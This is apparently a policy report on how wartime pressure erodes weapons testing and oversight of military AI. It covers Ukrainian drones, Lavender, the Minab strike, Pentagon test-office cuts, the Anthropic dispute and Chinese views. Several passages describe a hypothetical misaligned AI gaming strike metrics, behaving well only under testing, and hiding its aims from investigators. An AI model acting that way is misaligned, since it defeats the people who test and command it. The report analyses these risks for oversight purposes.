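Drone makers in Ukraine do much of their testing at the front. A company can give a new drone model to a friendly unit, learn that it loses its target over snow, and send revised software.

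Ukraine's official approval process for drones is fairly light. Before the defence ministry buys a drone in bulk, it normally "codifies" the model, which means clearing it for use and entering it in the military's supply catalogue. The government has simplified this process during the war. Units also get drones from charities, buy them directly and modify them in their own workshops. In July 2025 Brave1, the government's defence-technology agency, invited foreign companies to send new weapons for trials at the front. Units earn points for strikes they can confirm on video and can spend the points on more drones through an online market.

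This gives makers a strong reason to fix a drone that misses, because units will otherwise buy another maker's. The units are doing part of an operational test office's job. But they judge whether the drone helps them this month, and have little reason to look for rare behaviour that has not yet caused them trouble.

The most widespread form of autonomy is terminal guidance, software that keeps a drone on the target its pilot has chosen when jamming cuts the link. It has spread since 2025, but from a low base. Auterion, one of the larger suppliers, said it would deliver 33,000 guidance kits in 2025, when Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones. Other firms also sold guidance, so the share of drones with terminal guidance was higher than the ratio of those two figures.

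Software that finds targets by itself is less trusted. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, found that every Ukrainian drone company she spoke to left the final decision to strike to a person, because the risk to civilians was too high. The company behind the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, told New Scientist in 2023 that its drones had carried out a small number of attacks without human oversight, but it was describing its own product. Russia has gone further, with the Molniya that flew without an antenna and the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

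Drones have performed much worse at the front than advertisements suggest. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence think tank, reported in early 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the pilot's skill and the part of the front. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served in a drone unit there, wrote in *War on the Rocks* that year that, by his own count, 43 percent of his unit's sorties hit the intended target. The figure fell to between 20 and 30 percent when he included missions that the unit had to turn down because of weather, faults or interference. Pilots flew most of these drones by hand, so the numbers don't measure autonomy, but they give a baseline for judging the 70 to 80 percent success rate estimated for guided drones.

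Matviyuk, a Ukrainian developer, told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets, "because they are all still camouflaged". A manufacturer has little reason to invent such an unflattering figure, but it covers only missed targets. Missing targets makes a drone a poor weapon but may not endanger bystanders. A drone that mistakes even one tractor in 50 for a tank could kill farmers, and the rate of such mistakes is much harder to find out, especially under jamming.

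American figures show a similar weakness. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Livingstone cites. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. Newer software has probably improved on this.

After more than four years of full-scale war in Ukraine, people still choose most targets. This is real restraint, but the developers explain it mainly by saying that the software makes too many mistakes. If the software gets better at seeing through camouflage, the same reasoning will favour removing the person from the decision.

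### Lavender in Gaza

Israel's use of AI in Gaza raised the opposite worry, that officers had accepted a machine's judgment knowing it was often wrong. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, writing for +972 Magazine and Local Call, described a system called Lavender, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said it gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

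About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time. The army then gave general permission to use Lavender's lists, without requiring officers to examine the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent around 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. At that speed, one person working eight-hour days could check all 37,000 names in 26 days. If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants.

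The officers described some reasons for mistakes. Lavender looked for patterns of communication, which a police officer or a militant's relative might share. It could also follow a phone that had passed to a new owner.

The sources said the army had relaxed other limits at the same time. They said it would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant, and that officers often bombed such men at home, with their families. To save time, the army usually didn't check who had died after strikes on low-ranking targets. An army that doesn't count the wrong people it has killed can't find out whether the 90 percent figure was accurate, which makes errors harder to correct.

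The Israeli army denied the central claim. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether somebody was one, and that the system was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and check that an attack was lawful. These accounts conflict, but perhaps not completely. The army could officially describe the program as a database and require a full review, while tired officers with a quota treated a high score as an order. Outsiders can't tell how common that was from six anonymous interviews and an official statement.

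If the officers' account is right, the army did a rough test of Lavender, knew its error rate and decided the rate was acceptable. Testing alone could not have prevented that decision.

### The 2026 war with Iran

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had already used AI to help find targets. In February 2024 its chief technology officer said that machine learning had supported strikes in Iraq. Airwars describes this as the first public statement of its kind about particular American strikes. The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes caused one civilian casualty.

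According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House said that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran. That is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes.

Staff planned strikes with Maven Smart System, which can suggest targets, rank them and recommend munitions. Albergotti (2026) says in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that it can condense hours or days of work into minutes. Claude, Anthropic's language model, summarised documents for the system. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to pick out points of interest for intelligence officers. It is unclear how many of the 13,000 targets the software first suggested.

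On February 28, the war's first day, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab. Iranian state media said that 168 children and 14 adults died. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. According to Just Security, between 2013 and 2016 the school was fenced off from the base, given its own public entrances, and painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency's records still listed it as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly turned those records into coordinates without checking them against recent images.

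The published evidence suggests that AI did not cause the mistake, although critics blamed it at once. Former officers and others familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that the compound was a "deliberate" target, probably from a list that people had compiled over decades. Image-comparison software might have detected the new walls if somebody had asked for a check, but it is unclear whether anybody did. Officials also told the New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. The Washington Post (2026) attributed the mistake to a probable intelligence error on the target list. Most of these sources were anonymous, and some may have wanted to protect a valuable program, but their accounts agree.

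The human failure looked worse in July, when Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence about possible targets was badly out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The warnings were built into the software used to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder reports that the military also missed a note identifying the building as a school.

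So old data caused the error, and people let it through by skipping a check, despite a warning from the targeting software. AI may still have contributed indirectly by helping staff prepare strikes faster than anyone was ready to check them, though nobody has shown that this happened at Minab.

A proper check would not have needed many staff. If a reviewer took half an hour to compare each target with recent images and search for it online, 13,000 targets would take 6,500 hours, or about 21 people working eight hours a day for 38 days. Strikes were not spread evenly, and some targets need much longer than half an hour, but staff could have reviewed fixed sites such as the Minab compound before the war began.

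The Pentagon had been cutting the staff who worked to reduce civilian harm. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that a programme launched in 2022 had called for planners to map where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025 and also lowered the rank needed to authorise lethal force. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm went from ten people to one, according to Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, found that the department also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

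Correction has been slow. Within a week, analysts had finished the first two stages of damage assessment, which cover basic questions such as whether a strike hit its target. Their findings indicated that the United States was responsible. The third stage, a full review of the intelligence, almost always follows a notable strike, but Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered it by early July. A US official replied that a separate, independent investigation was meant to replace it, and that the failures went back years and needed further study. The investigator had submitted findings in April, but Central Command shared them with only a handful of officers, so commanders who were still launching strikes could not learn from them. On July 13 lawmakers again demanded their release (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

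### How war wears checks down

The cases line up as follows. The entries for Lavender rest on the officers' account, which the Israeli army disputes.

| Case | Check missing or cut short | Who allowed it | What went wrong | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 14 | Live firing before production | Navy's Bureau of Ordnance | Ran deep, exploded early or not at all | 21 months |
| M16 | Tropical trials, rate of fire with new powder | Army officials | Jammed | About two years for the main fixes |
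| Ukrainian drone software | Long trials before use | Ministry, units and makers | Overlooks camouflaged targets | Frequent updates |
| Lavender | Careful review of each name | Army command | Marked people who were not militants | None made public |
| Minab strike | Updating old intelligence | Senior US commanders | School listed as part of a base | Findings still withheld in July 2026 |

Testers find delay more difficult to defend in wartime, because a commander can name the soldiers who died while waiting, whereas in peacetime another six months of testing mostly costs the programme money. The harm from a bad weapon is harder to picture in advance, and officials can often blame it on somebody else afterwards, as the Bureau of Ordnance blamed the submarine crews. Rushing can still be rational, as with the MRAP, where waiting would probably have lost more lives than it saved.

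Combat also starts to replace the test range. It provides real enemies and far more trials than any tester could run, but nobody is there to take measurements. Lockwood learned more about how deep torpedoes ran by firing a few at a net than the Navy had from firing 800 in battle. The Army lost track of 10 of the 12 rifles it had sent to Vietnam to learn from.

Exceptions then turn into habits. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in her 1996 book on the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Engineers had accepted damage to the shuttle's seals on flight after flight because no disaster had followed. A commander who overrides a warning about old intelligence usually does no harm, because most sites identified as bases in old records are still bases. If one record in 200 is dangerously wrong, he has about a 61 percent chance of overriding 100 warnings without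 harm, and by then he sees the warning as a nuisance.

Militaries also weaken testing and restraint in peacetime. The US Navy neglected testing of the Mark 14 torpedo in the 1920s and 1930s, and the Pentagon ended its civilian-harm programme months before attacking Iran. In both cases, the loss of these checks did serious damage once war began. A military that wants to be careful in a war therefore needs the staff, data and test ranges in place beforehand.

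### What combat corrects, and what it may miss

War can also make a military more careful, because soldiers can die when their equipment fails, which gives them a stronger incentive than any test office has to make sure it works. The Mark 14 torpedo had been considered a finished weapon for years, but submarine captains doubted it within weeks of using it in combat. Ukrainian units stop buying drones that miss.

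This kind of correction needs somebody to see the failure, recognise it as one, and be able to act on it or reach someone who can. *Tinosa*'s crew could hear torpedoes strike the tanker without exploding. It also helps if the victims are on the same side as the military responsible. American soldiers could write home about their failing rifles, and Congress listened. People in Minab or Gaza have much less influence over the militaries that bombed them.

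The error in the Minab strike is harder to correct through combat experience than a fault that makes torpedoes fail, because the missile seems to have worked. It precisely hit the building someone had aimed at, so a check limited to whether it reached its coordinates would have recorded a success. The mistake was in the choice of target, and much of the evidence came from journalists, satellite images and videos rather than from the weapon's performance.

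A misaligned AI could be even harder to detect than a faulty torpedo. Suppose a sound torpedo works 90 percent of the time and a faulty design works 30 percent of the time. If a crew fires ten and three work, that result is about 30,000 times more likely with the faulty design, so ten shots are nearly enough to identify the fault. Suppose instead that an AI planner with the intended aim and one with a different aim both succeed on 95 percent of ordinary missions. Even 10,000 missions would not help anyone tell them apart unless the two aims called for different actions in some of them.

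One can imagine this happening under Ukraine's points system. An AI that learned to plan strikes from video-confirmed results might come to prefer targets that burn visibly on camera over a fuel store hidden under a roof. Every strike would hit a real enemy target and raise the unit's score. A good staff might eventually notice that the enemy's supplies were still arriving, but only by looking beyond the score.

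Combat success also tends to earn a system more authority. The Army came to rely on Patriot's automatic mode after 1991, and that reliance contributed to friendly-fire shootdowns in 2003. If an AI performed well while pursuing another aim, the evidence available to commanders would give them good reason to assign it more missions, widen its access and supervise it less. Failures elsewhere may have the same effect. After the Minab strike, some targeting experts hoped that more AI would prevent such errors, for instance by automatically checking targets against public maps, and The Decoder reports that the Pentagon then announced an initiative on AI agents. An automatic check might well have saved the school, but it would also make the military more dependent on software that has to be verified.

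War might still expose a misaligned system that testers had passed. It produces situations that nobody thought to simulate, and an AI that behaved well only because it recognised a test might act differently on real missions. But by then the AI would have real weapons or access. The Navy took 21 months to find out what was wrong with the Mark 14 torpedo, and it was able to do so because the faults stayed the same while people looked for them. A capable AI might notice the investigation and change its behaviour until the investigation ended.

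## Has US policy since 2025 weakened the brake?

Between May 2025 and November 2026, the Trump administration cut most of the staff who independently check weapons, ordered the military to adopt AI faster, and moved to drop an AI supplier that wanted limits on how the Pentagon used its model. The first cuts came nine months before the United States attacked Iran, so war doesn't explain all of this. Hegseth explains the changes by saying the old checks had become slow enough to endanger troops.

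### Cuts to the operational test office

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the operational test office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. In the order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He allowed seven days to send layoff notices and end all contractor support, and expected to save more than $300 million a year.

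That is about four-fifths of the office's budget, which CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* put at $377 million. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* counted about 94 staff before the order and 46 after it. Auditors later used a different measure and found 126 authorised civilian posts, of which the office had filled 106, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The office also lost 100 to 200 contractors, many of them from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that managed the Pentagon's raw test data.

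Robert Behler, who ran the office in Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could do everything the law requires of it. Its annual report for 2024 alone ran to 498 pages. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said the cuts would reverse a policy set by Congress. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief under Biden, noted that the services have their own testers but feared they lacked the clout to get faults fixed. Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary, valued the office's work but called it "burdensome" and thought some scaling back might make sense.

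Others suspected that Hegseth wanted to protect Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system that the office had just decided to oversee. "No testers, no failures", said Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist. When a senator asked about this in June 2025, Hegseth replied that his concerns were not specific to Golden Dome. Global Defence Technology's *Test subject* reports that he cited years of unnecessary delay caused by several parts of the Pentagon duplicating each other's decisions.

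The Senate committee asked GAO, Congress's auditor, to examine the effects of the cuts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published 13 months after Hegseth's order, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. The office's staff told GAO that they had taken on more weapons programmes, some in fields they didn't know well. They had also lost access to the central test data for about two months and had too few secure rooms for classified work.

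The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 weapons programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, although some of those removed had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. Before the cuts, the office had about two programmes for each authorised civilian post. By January 2026, when it had recovered to 45 posts, it had nearly four programmes per post and much less help from contractors.

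The recovery was uneven: GAO found that the cyber team was back to nine of its original ten posts, while the land warfare team had five of its original 19. Military Times reported that the office had abolished its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. That loss could matter a good deal for AI, because the office's manual still lacks procedures for testing generative models, and somebody has to develop them.

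Congress has pushed back through its defence policy law for fiscal 2026, which requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties, as the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth. The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request would still cut the office's funds by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. By May 2026 the office had also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganisation had affected testing.

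### What did Hegseth mean by "imperfect alignment"?

In a speech in November 2025, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance that the Pentagon buys something late, overpriced or faulty. Operational risk is the chance that troops fail or die on a mission, perhaps because they lack a weapon that was stuck in testing. The argument works for a radio that arrives three years late, but less well for a weapon that is itself dangerous, because any fault that testers miss becomes an operational risk as soon as troops use it.

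He applied the same reasoning to AI in his strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he told the Department of War to accept that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". To an AI researcher, this looks like a decision to field systems that may have the wrong aims.

That is probably not what Hegseth meant. He never defines "alignment" in the memorandum or discusses AI systems that pursue unintended aims. He uses related words to describe agreement between policies: the strategy is "aligned with" the president's AI plan, and officials must ensure that existing guidance "aligns with" the new orders. The disputed sentence comes in a paragraph about how fast the department learns and adopts technology. He most likely meant that offices should not wait until all their plans and rules agree. He may also have meant that a system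 need not fit its task perfectly.

Even on the bureaucratic reading, the memorandum could reward misaligned AI. Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to measure how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Future funding will depend mainly on usage and mission impact. He did not ask for a count of errors or unexpected behaviour. An assistant that had learned to please its users could attract more funding through high usage, whether or not its answers were right.

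Hegseth also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by law. The board can't cancel the operational testing that Congress requires for major weapons. But many of the Pentagon's AI-specific requirements, including those in its testing manual, are department policy, so the board may be able to waive them. It isn't publicly clear what the board has waived.

In a January 12 speech covered by Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treated barriers to data sharing, test and evaluation, and contracting as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The memorandum lists testing itself among the blockers, which makes it harder to read his remark as a call to remove obstacles to testing. On either reading, a tester who asked for another month would have to explain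 why the delay would not endanger troops.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's memorandum also called for AI models without usage limits that might restrict lawful military work, and gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to the department's AI contracts. Anthropic was already resisting this demand. Defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

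The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on the use of Claude. The company gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be, and that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

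Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. The serious argument for his position is that elected leaders and the officers under them answer for how the country fights, while a software company does not, and that a commander can't stop in the middle of an operation to negotiate terms of service. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later said Anthropic had told officials that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Thayer (2026) made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. He accepted that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but not that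 it may keep control over lawful military uses of a product the military depends on.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree, but at 3:47 p.m. that day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The United States attacked Iran the next day, while Claude was still summarising documents for Maven.

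Michael gave the official reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle, and that the model was a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. Anthropic replied with evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it or see what users ask. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic would have to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before use.

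Two courts have reached opposite results under different laws. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and misused a law meant to stop sabotage by adversaries. The judge noted that the government had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat, and was discussing work with Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

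On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work that the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by contract. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar Anthropic's products from defence work. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as open in mid-November.

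In this dispute Anthropic, the supplier, asked for more caution about autonomous weapons than the military did. But its two limits would have been a weak brake on misaligned AI. They existed only in a contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see what the Pentagon was doing. They also left out some of the uses that most worry people concerned about AI takeover, such as offensive cyber operations, which the terms for military users allowed by January 2026.

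The government's argument could have led to a much stronger brake. At a hearing in May, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Many AI safety researchers would agree, but the same is true of every large language model, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than the others. If unpredictability were the real objection, the Pentagon would have had reason to hold back its other suppliers' models too. Instead it distrusted only Anthropic and kept seeking the latest models from the other companies.

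### Adoption and assurance in the June memorandum

On June 5, Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that turned part of this dispute into general policy. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum on the same subject. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first".

In his national security memorandum on AI, Trump told agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff "without delay" and gave them 120 days to rewrite their buying procedures accordingly. He also ordered agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reads this as aimed at companies that keep limiting how the government uses their technology. Agencies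 can grant exceptions for up to a year, including for testing.

The policies that companies must respect cover reliability and control, so an official could in principle use the same clause against a supplier whose AI kept misbehaving. But a supplier that saw Anthropic lose its military business may well keep its doubts to itself. The Pentagon would then lose useful information, because a developer usually knows more than any customer about how its model fails.

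The memorandum imposes substantive assurance duties. The AI that agencies adopt must be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what it does and take corrective action. It must also be robust, including in conditions its designers did not intend it for. Trump called for an AI test range, if Congress funds it, and told agencies to prioritize research on making AI reliable and controllable. The standard testing methods he ordered were due for White House review by October 3.

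If agencies do this work well, it could fill the gap left by the test office's manual. Trump gave the job to the intelligence director and to the defense secretary, who must work through the head of the National Security Agency. That agency specializes in codes and hacking, so its methods may be better at catching intruders than at finding unintended aims in AI systems. Some of the methods may also stay classified. The memorandum does not require adoption to wait until the methods exist.

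### Recording a refusal as a risk

On November 5, 2026, Hegseth changed the incentives for officials who approve defences against drones. Unidentified drones had been flying over American bases, and he wanted commanders to get jammers and other counter-drone weapons sooner. Vincent (2026) writes in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth told senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use such equipment as a "risk of inaction" and to report each case to the task force that runs the Pentagon's counter-drone work.

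Officials in large organisations usually have more to fear from approving something than from delaying it. An official who approves a jammer will be traced by investigators if it disrupts a civilian airliner, but if he asks for another study and a drone photographs the base in the meantime, few people will connect that to the delay.

Suppose an accident would do his career 100 times as much harm as an ordinary delay. If he thought only of himself, he would refuse any device with more than a 1 percent chance of causing one. Now suppose that a reported "risk of inaction" makes delay ten times as costly to him. He would approve devices with up to a 10 percent chance of an accident, although the devices are no safer than before. (The numbers are invented, and most officials care about more than their careers.)

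The old threshold may have been too cautious. Drones can kill people on a base, and an official who delays the base's defences should have to consider that risk. Hegseth also kept some checks. The services must still send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's lawyers, but the reviews now go through the legal adviser of the task force that is trying to speed things up. A fairer system would also record approvals that went badly, so that officials had reason to fear bad approvals as well as needless delays.

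By itself, the change probably adds little to the danger from misaligned AI. Many counter-drone weapons are simple, and Directive 3000.09 already exempts jammers and supervised defences of bases from senior review. The change would matter much more if the Pentagon applied the same rule to AI agents with access to networks or command systems. A tester who suspected that an agent had learned the wrong aim might only be able to point to some odd behaviour and ask for more time. Under this rule, the request for more time would be recorded as a risk, but the suspicion behind it might not be.

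### Has anything untested reached the troops?

No public evidence shows that these changes have put an untested AI system into service. GAO found a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not identify a weapon with a fault that testers missed because of the cuts. The services' own test agencies, which run most operational trials, still exist. The California court's account of how the Pentagon evaluates Claude also suggests that some testing of commercial AI is routine. Testers give each new model prompts that resemble real work, then compare its answers with earlier results and with people's answers.

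Hegseth also had good grounds for wanting to change how the Pentagon tests weapons. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for updating the department's policies, such as involving testers earlier and testing in repeated rounds with feedback from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven and partly agreed with five. These reforms could speed up testing without cutting testing staff. But according to the August 2026 letter from Warren and her colleagues, the department and the services had not addressed any of the recommendations.

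Some important programmes have lost independent oversight. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), lawmakers named a new Army assault aircraft, whose development the Army was trying to speed up, and several satellite projects that could warn of missiles. The Army can still test its aircraft, but the service that wants the aircraft will also be the main judge of whether it works, much as the Army was with the Sergeant York gun before the independent office disagreed.

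Outsiders also now have a harder time finding out about faults. By the end of July 2026 the test office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) covers the dispute that followed. POGO has posted an archive, but it contains only the old reports. Because fewer people are looking for faults and less of their work is public, the lack of a confirmed case is less reassuring than it would have been in 2024.

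## Do other countries' militaries share the caution?

American officials who want to adopt AI faster often point to rivals. If China and Russia will field AI without waiting for test results, an American who insists on waiting may look reckless. But the United States is less likely to fall behind by waiting if Chinese and Russian officers also distrust machines they can't predict. Most of the available evidence is about what armed forces say they believe, because they publish very little about which systems they have refused.

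### What Chinese officers and engineers write

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), hope to match or pass the US military through "intelligentization", their word for building AI into weapons, command and logistics. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, found many doubts about this effort in Chinese-language journals. He read 130 articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, and engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16.

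Many of the authors distrusted the technology. They complained that AI could not explain its recommendations, coped badly with surprises and might escape human control, and they worried about strikes on civilians or friendly troops. China also has little combat data to train AI on, because it has not fought a war in more than four decades, and exercises are a poor substitute. Experts at a naval academy wrote that the military still kept some of its data on paper. Even real battle data would be hard to label correctly, because an enemy would try to deceive whoever collected it. An enemy might also corrupt the training data directly.

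The authors wrote that nobody could try an autonomous weapon in every possible situation, that trials were expensive and sometimes dangerous, and that China lacked agreed standards for testing. American testers would recognise most of these problems, and Bresnick considers the authors' doubts about trustworthiness largely the same as the Pentagon's.

The authors generally favoured pressing on with military AI because they saw it as China's best chance of beating a stronger opponent, though at least one explicitly urged care in applying it. Their remedies were mostly better data, sensors, networks and standards.

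These journals are decent evidence of what Chinese specialists worry about, since the authors were writing for each other and had little reason to mislead foreigners. But they are weak evidence of what the PLA does, because many authors had no access to secret programmes and criticising the military can damage a career in China. Some engineers may also have described problems in the hope of getting funding to solve them.

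Official military writing has the same mixture of worry and ambition. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a Japanese army colonel, surveyed about 370 articles on military theory published in 2023 by *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper. He found warnings that unmanned weapons might act against their operators' intentions, but also predictions that AI would surpass most commanders and eventually dominate decisions from planning to combat. One article suggested that many problems of conventional warfare might vanish, just as the horse manure that once filled London's streets vanished when cars replaced horses. That comparison fits poorly with the worry about control, because giving machines more to do doesn't make them more likely to obey.

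### Do they worry about an AI with its own aims?

Chinese military authors write much more about enemy attacks and AI errors than about misaligned AI. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025 and found growing concern about weaknesses that adversaries could exploit. The articles covered hidden backdoors, invented facts and "information cocoons", in which an AI's users stop looking at anything else. They found little about AI agents acting beyond anyone's control, but note that such work may exist in classified journals, or that the PLA may leave it to civilian researchers.

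There is at least one exception. In January 2025 *PLA Daily* gave a full page to Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI roughly as capable as a person across all kinds of tasks. Both authors work at China's National Defense University, and Hu, who held the rank of major general, designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. They asked whether people could supervise something more intelligent than themselves, and wrote that AI must be "aligned" with human values. The article's English translator found no follow-up in later PLA writing, which turned to practical questions such as how to use DeepSeek's models.

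According to the South China Morning Post, a *PLA Daily* article also warned about a more everyday form of misalignment. It called AI flattery a "severe threat" in military use because models may endorse a user's blatant errors, and it blamed the problem partly on how developers train the models. A commander who shares this concern is worried about the goals a system has learned, even if he doesn't call the problem misalignment.

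### Does the Party trust its officers more than its machines?

China's Communist Party insists on commanding the armed forces, so it might seem unlikely to hand authority to software. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) quotes an article in *PLA Daily*, the party's military newspaper, saying that AI "must remain a tool guided by human judgment".

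In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) found that the newspaper's articles stating that a human commander has the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Most of that increase came from the newspaper writing more about AI. Its articles on AI rose from 967 to 2,513, and the share containing the statement rose from about 5 percent to about 6 percent. Still, the newspaper held this position through years of growing enthusiasm for AI. Lim counted phrases the institution was willing to print, so his figures can't show what officers privately think.

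Xi Jinping, China's leader, has removed many of the commanders whom the newspaper calls irreplaceable. Of the six men he appointed in 2022 to the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, five had gone by the end of January 2026. The only remaining members were Xi and an officer who had spent his career investigating misconduct. Lim discusses an argument by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul that China's leaders don't fully trust the chain of command and may want AI to make up for weak officers. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* raises the similar possibility that leaders could use AI in command to bypass disloyal officers.

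If this is right, the demand for control could push China towards AI. A leader who fears his generals may prefer a machine that seems to do exactly as he says, and may not check carefully whether it does. Wang and colleagues found no PLA articles specifically about making AI politically reliable. They suggest that the PLA may assume any system it adopts will be politically reliable.

Nobody has shown that Xi is replacing officers with software, and other features of the system would make that harder. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, thinks the PLA's centralised decision-making may limit how well it uses AI advice. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal*, PLA authors also want front-line commanders to plan more for themselves. This is difficult when purges teach officers to wait for orders.

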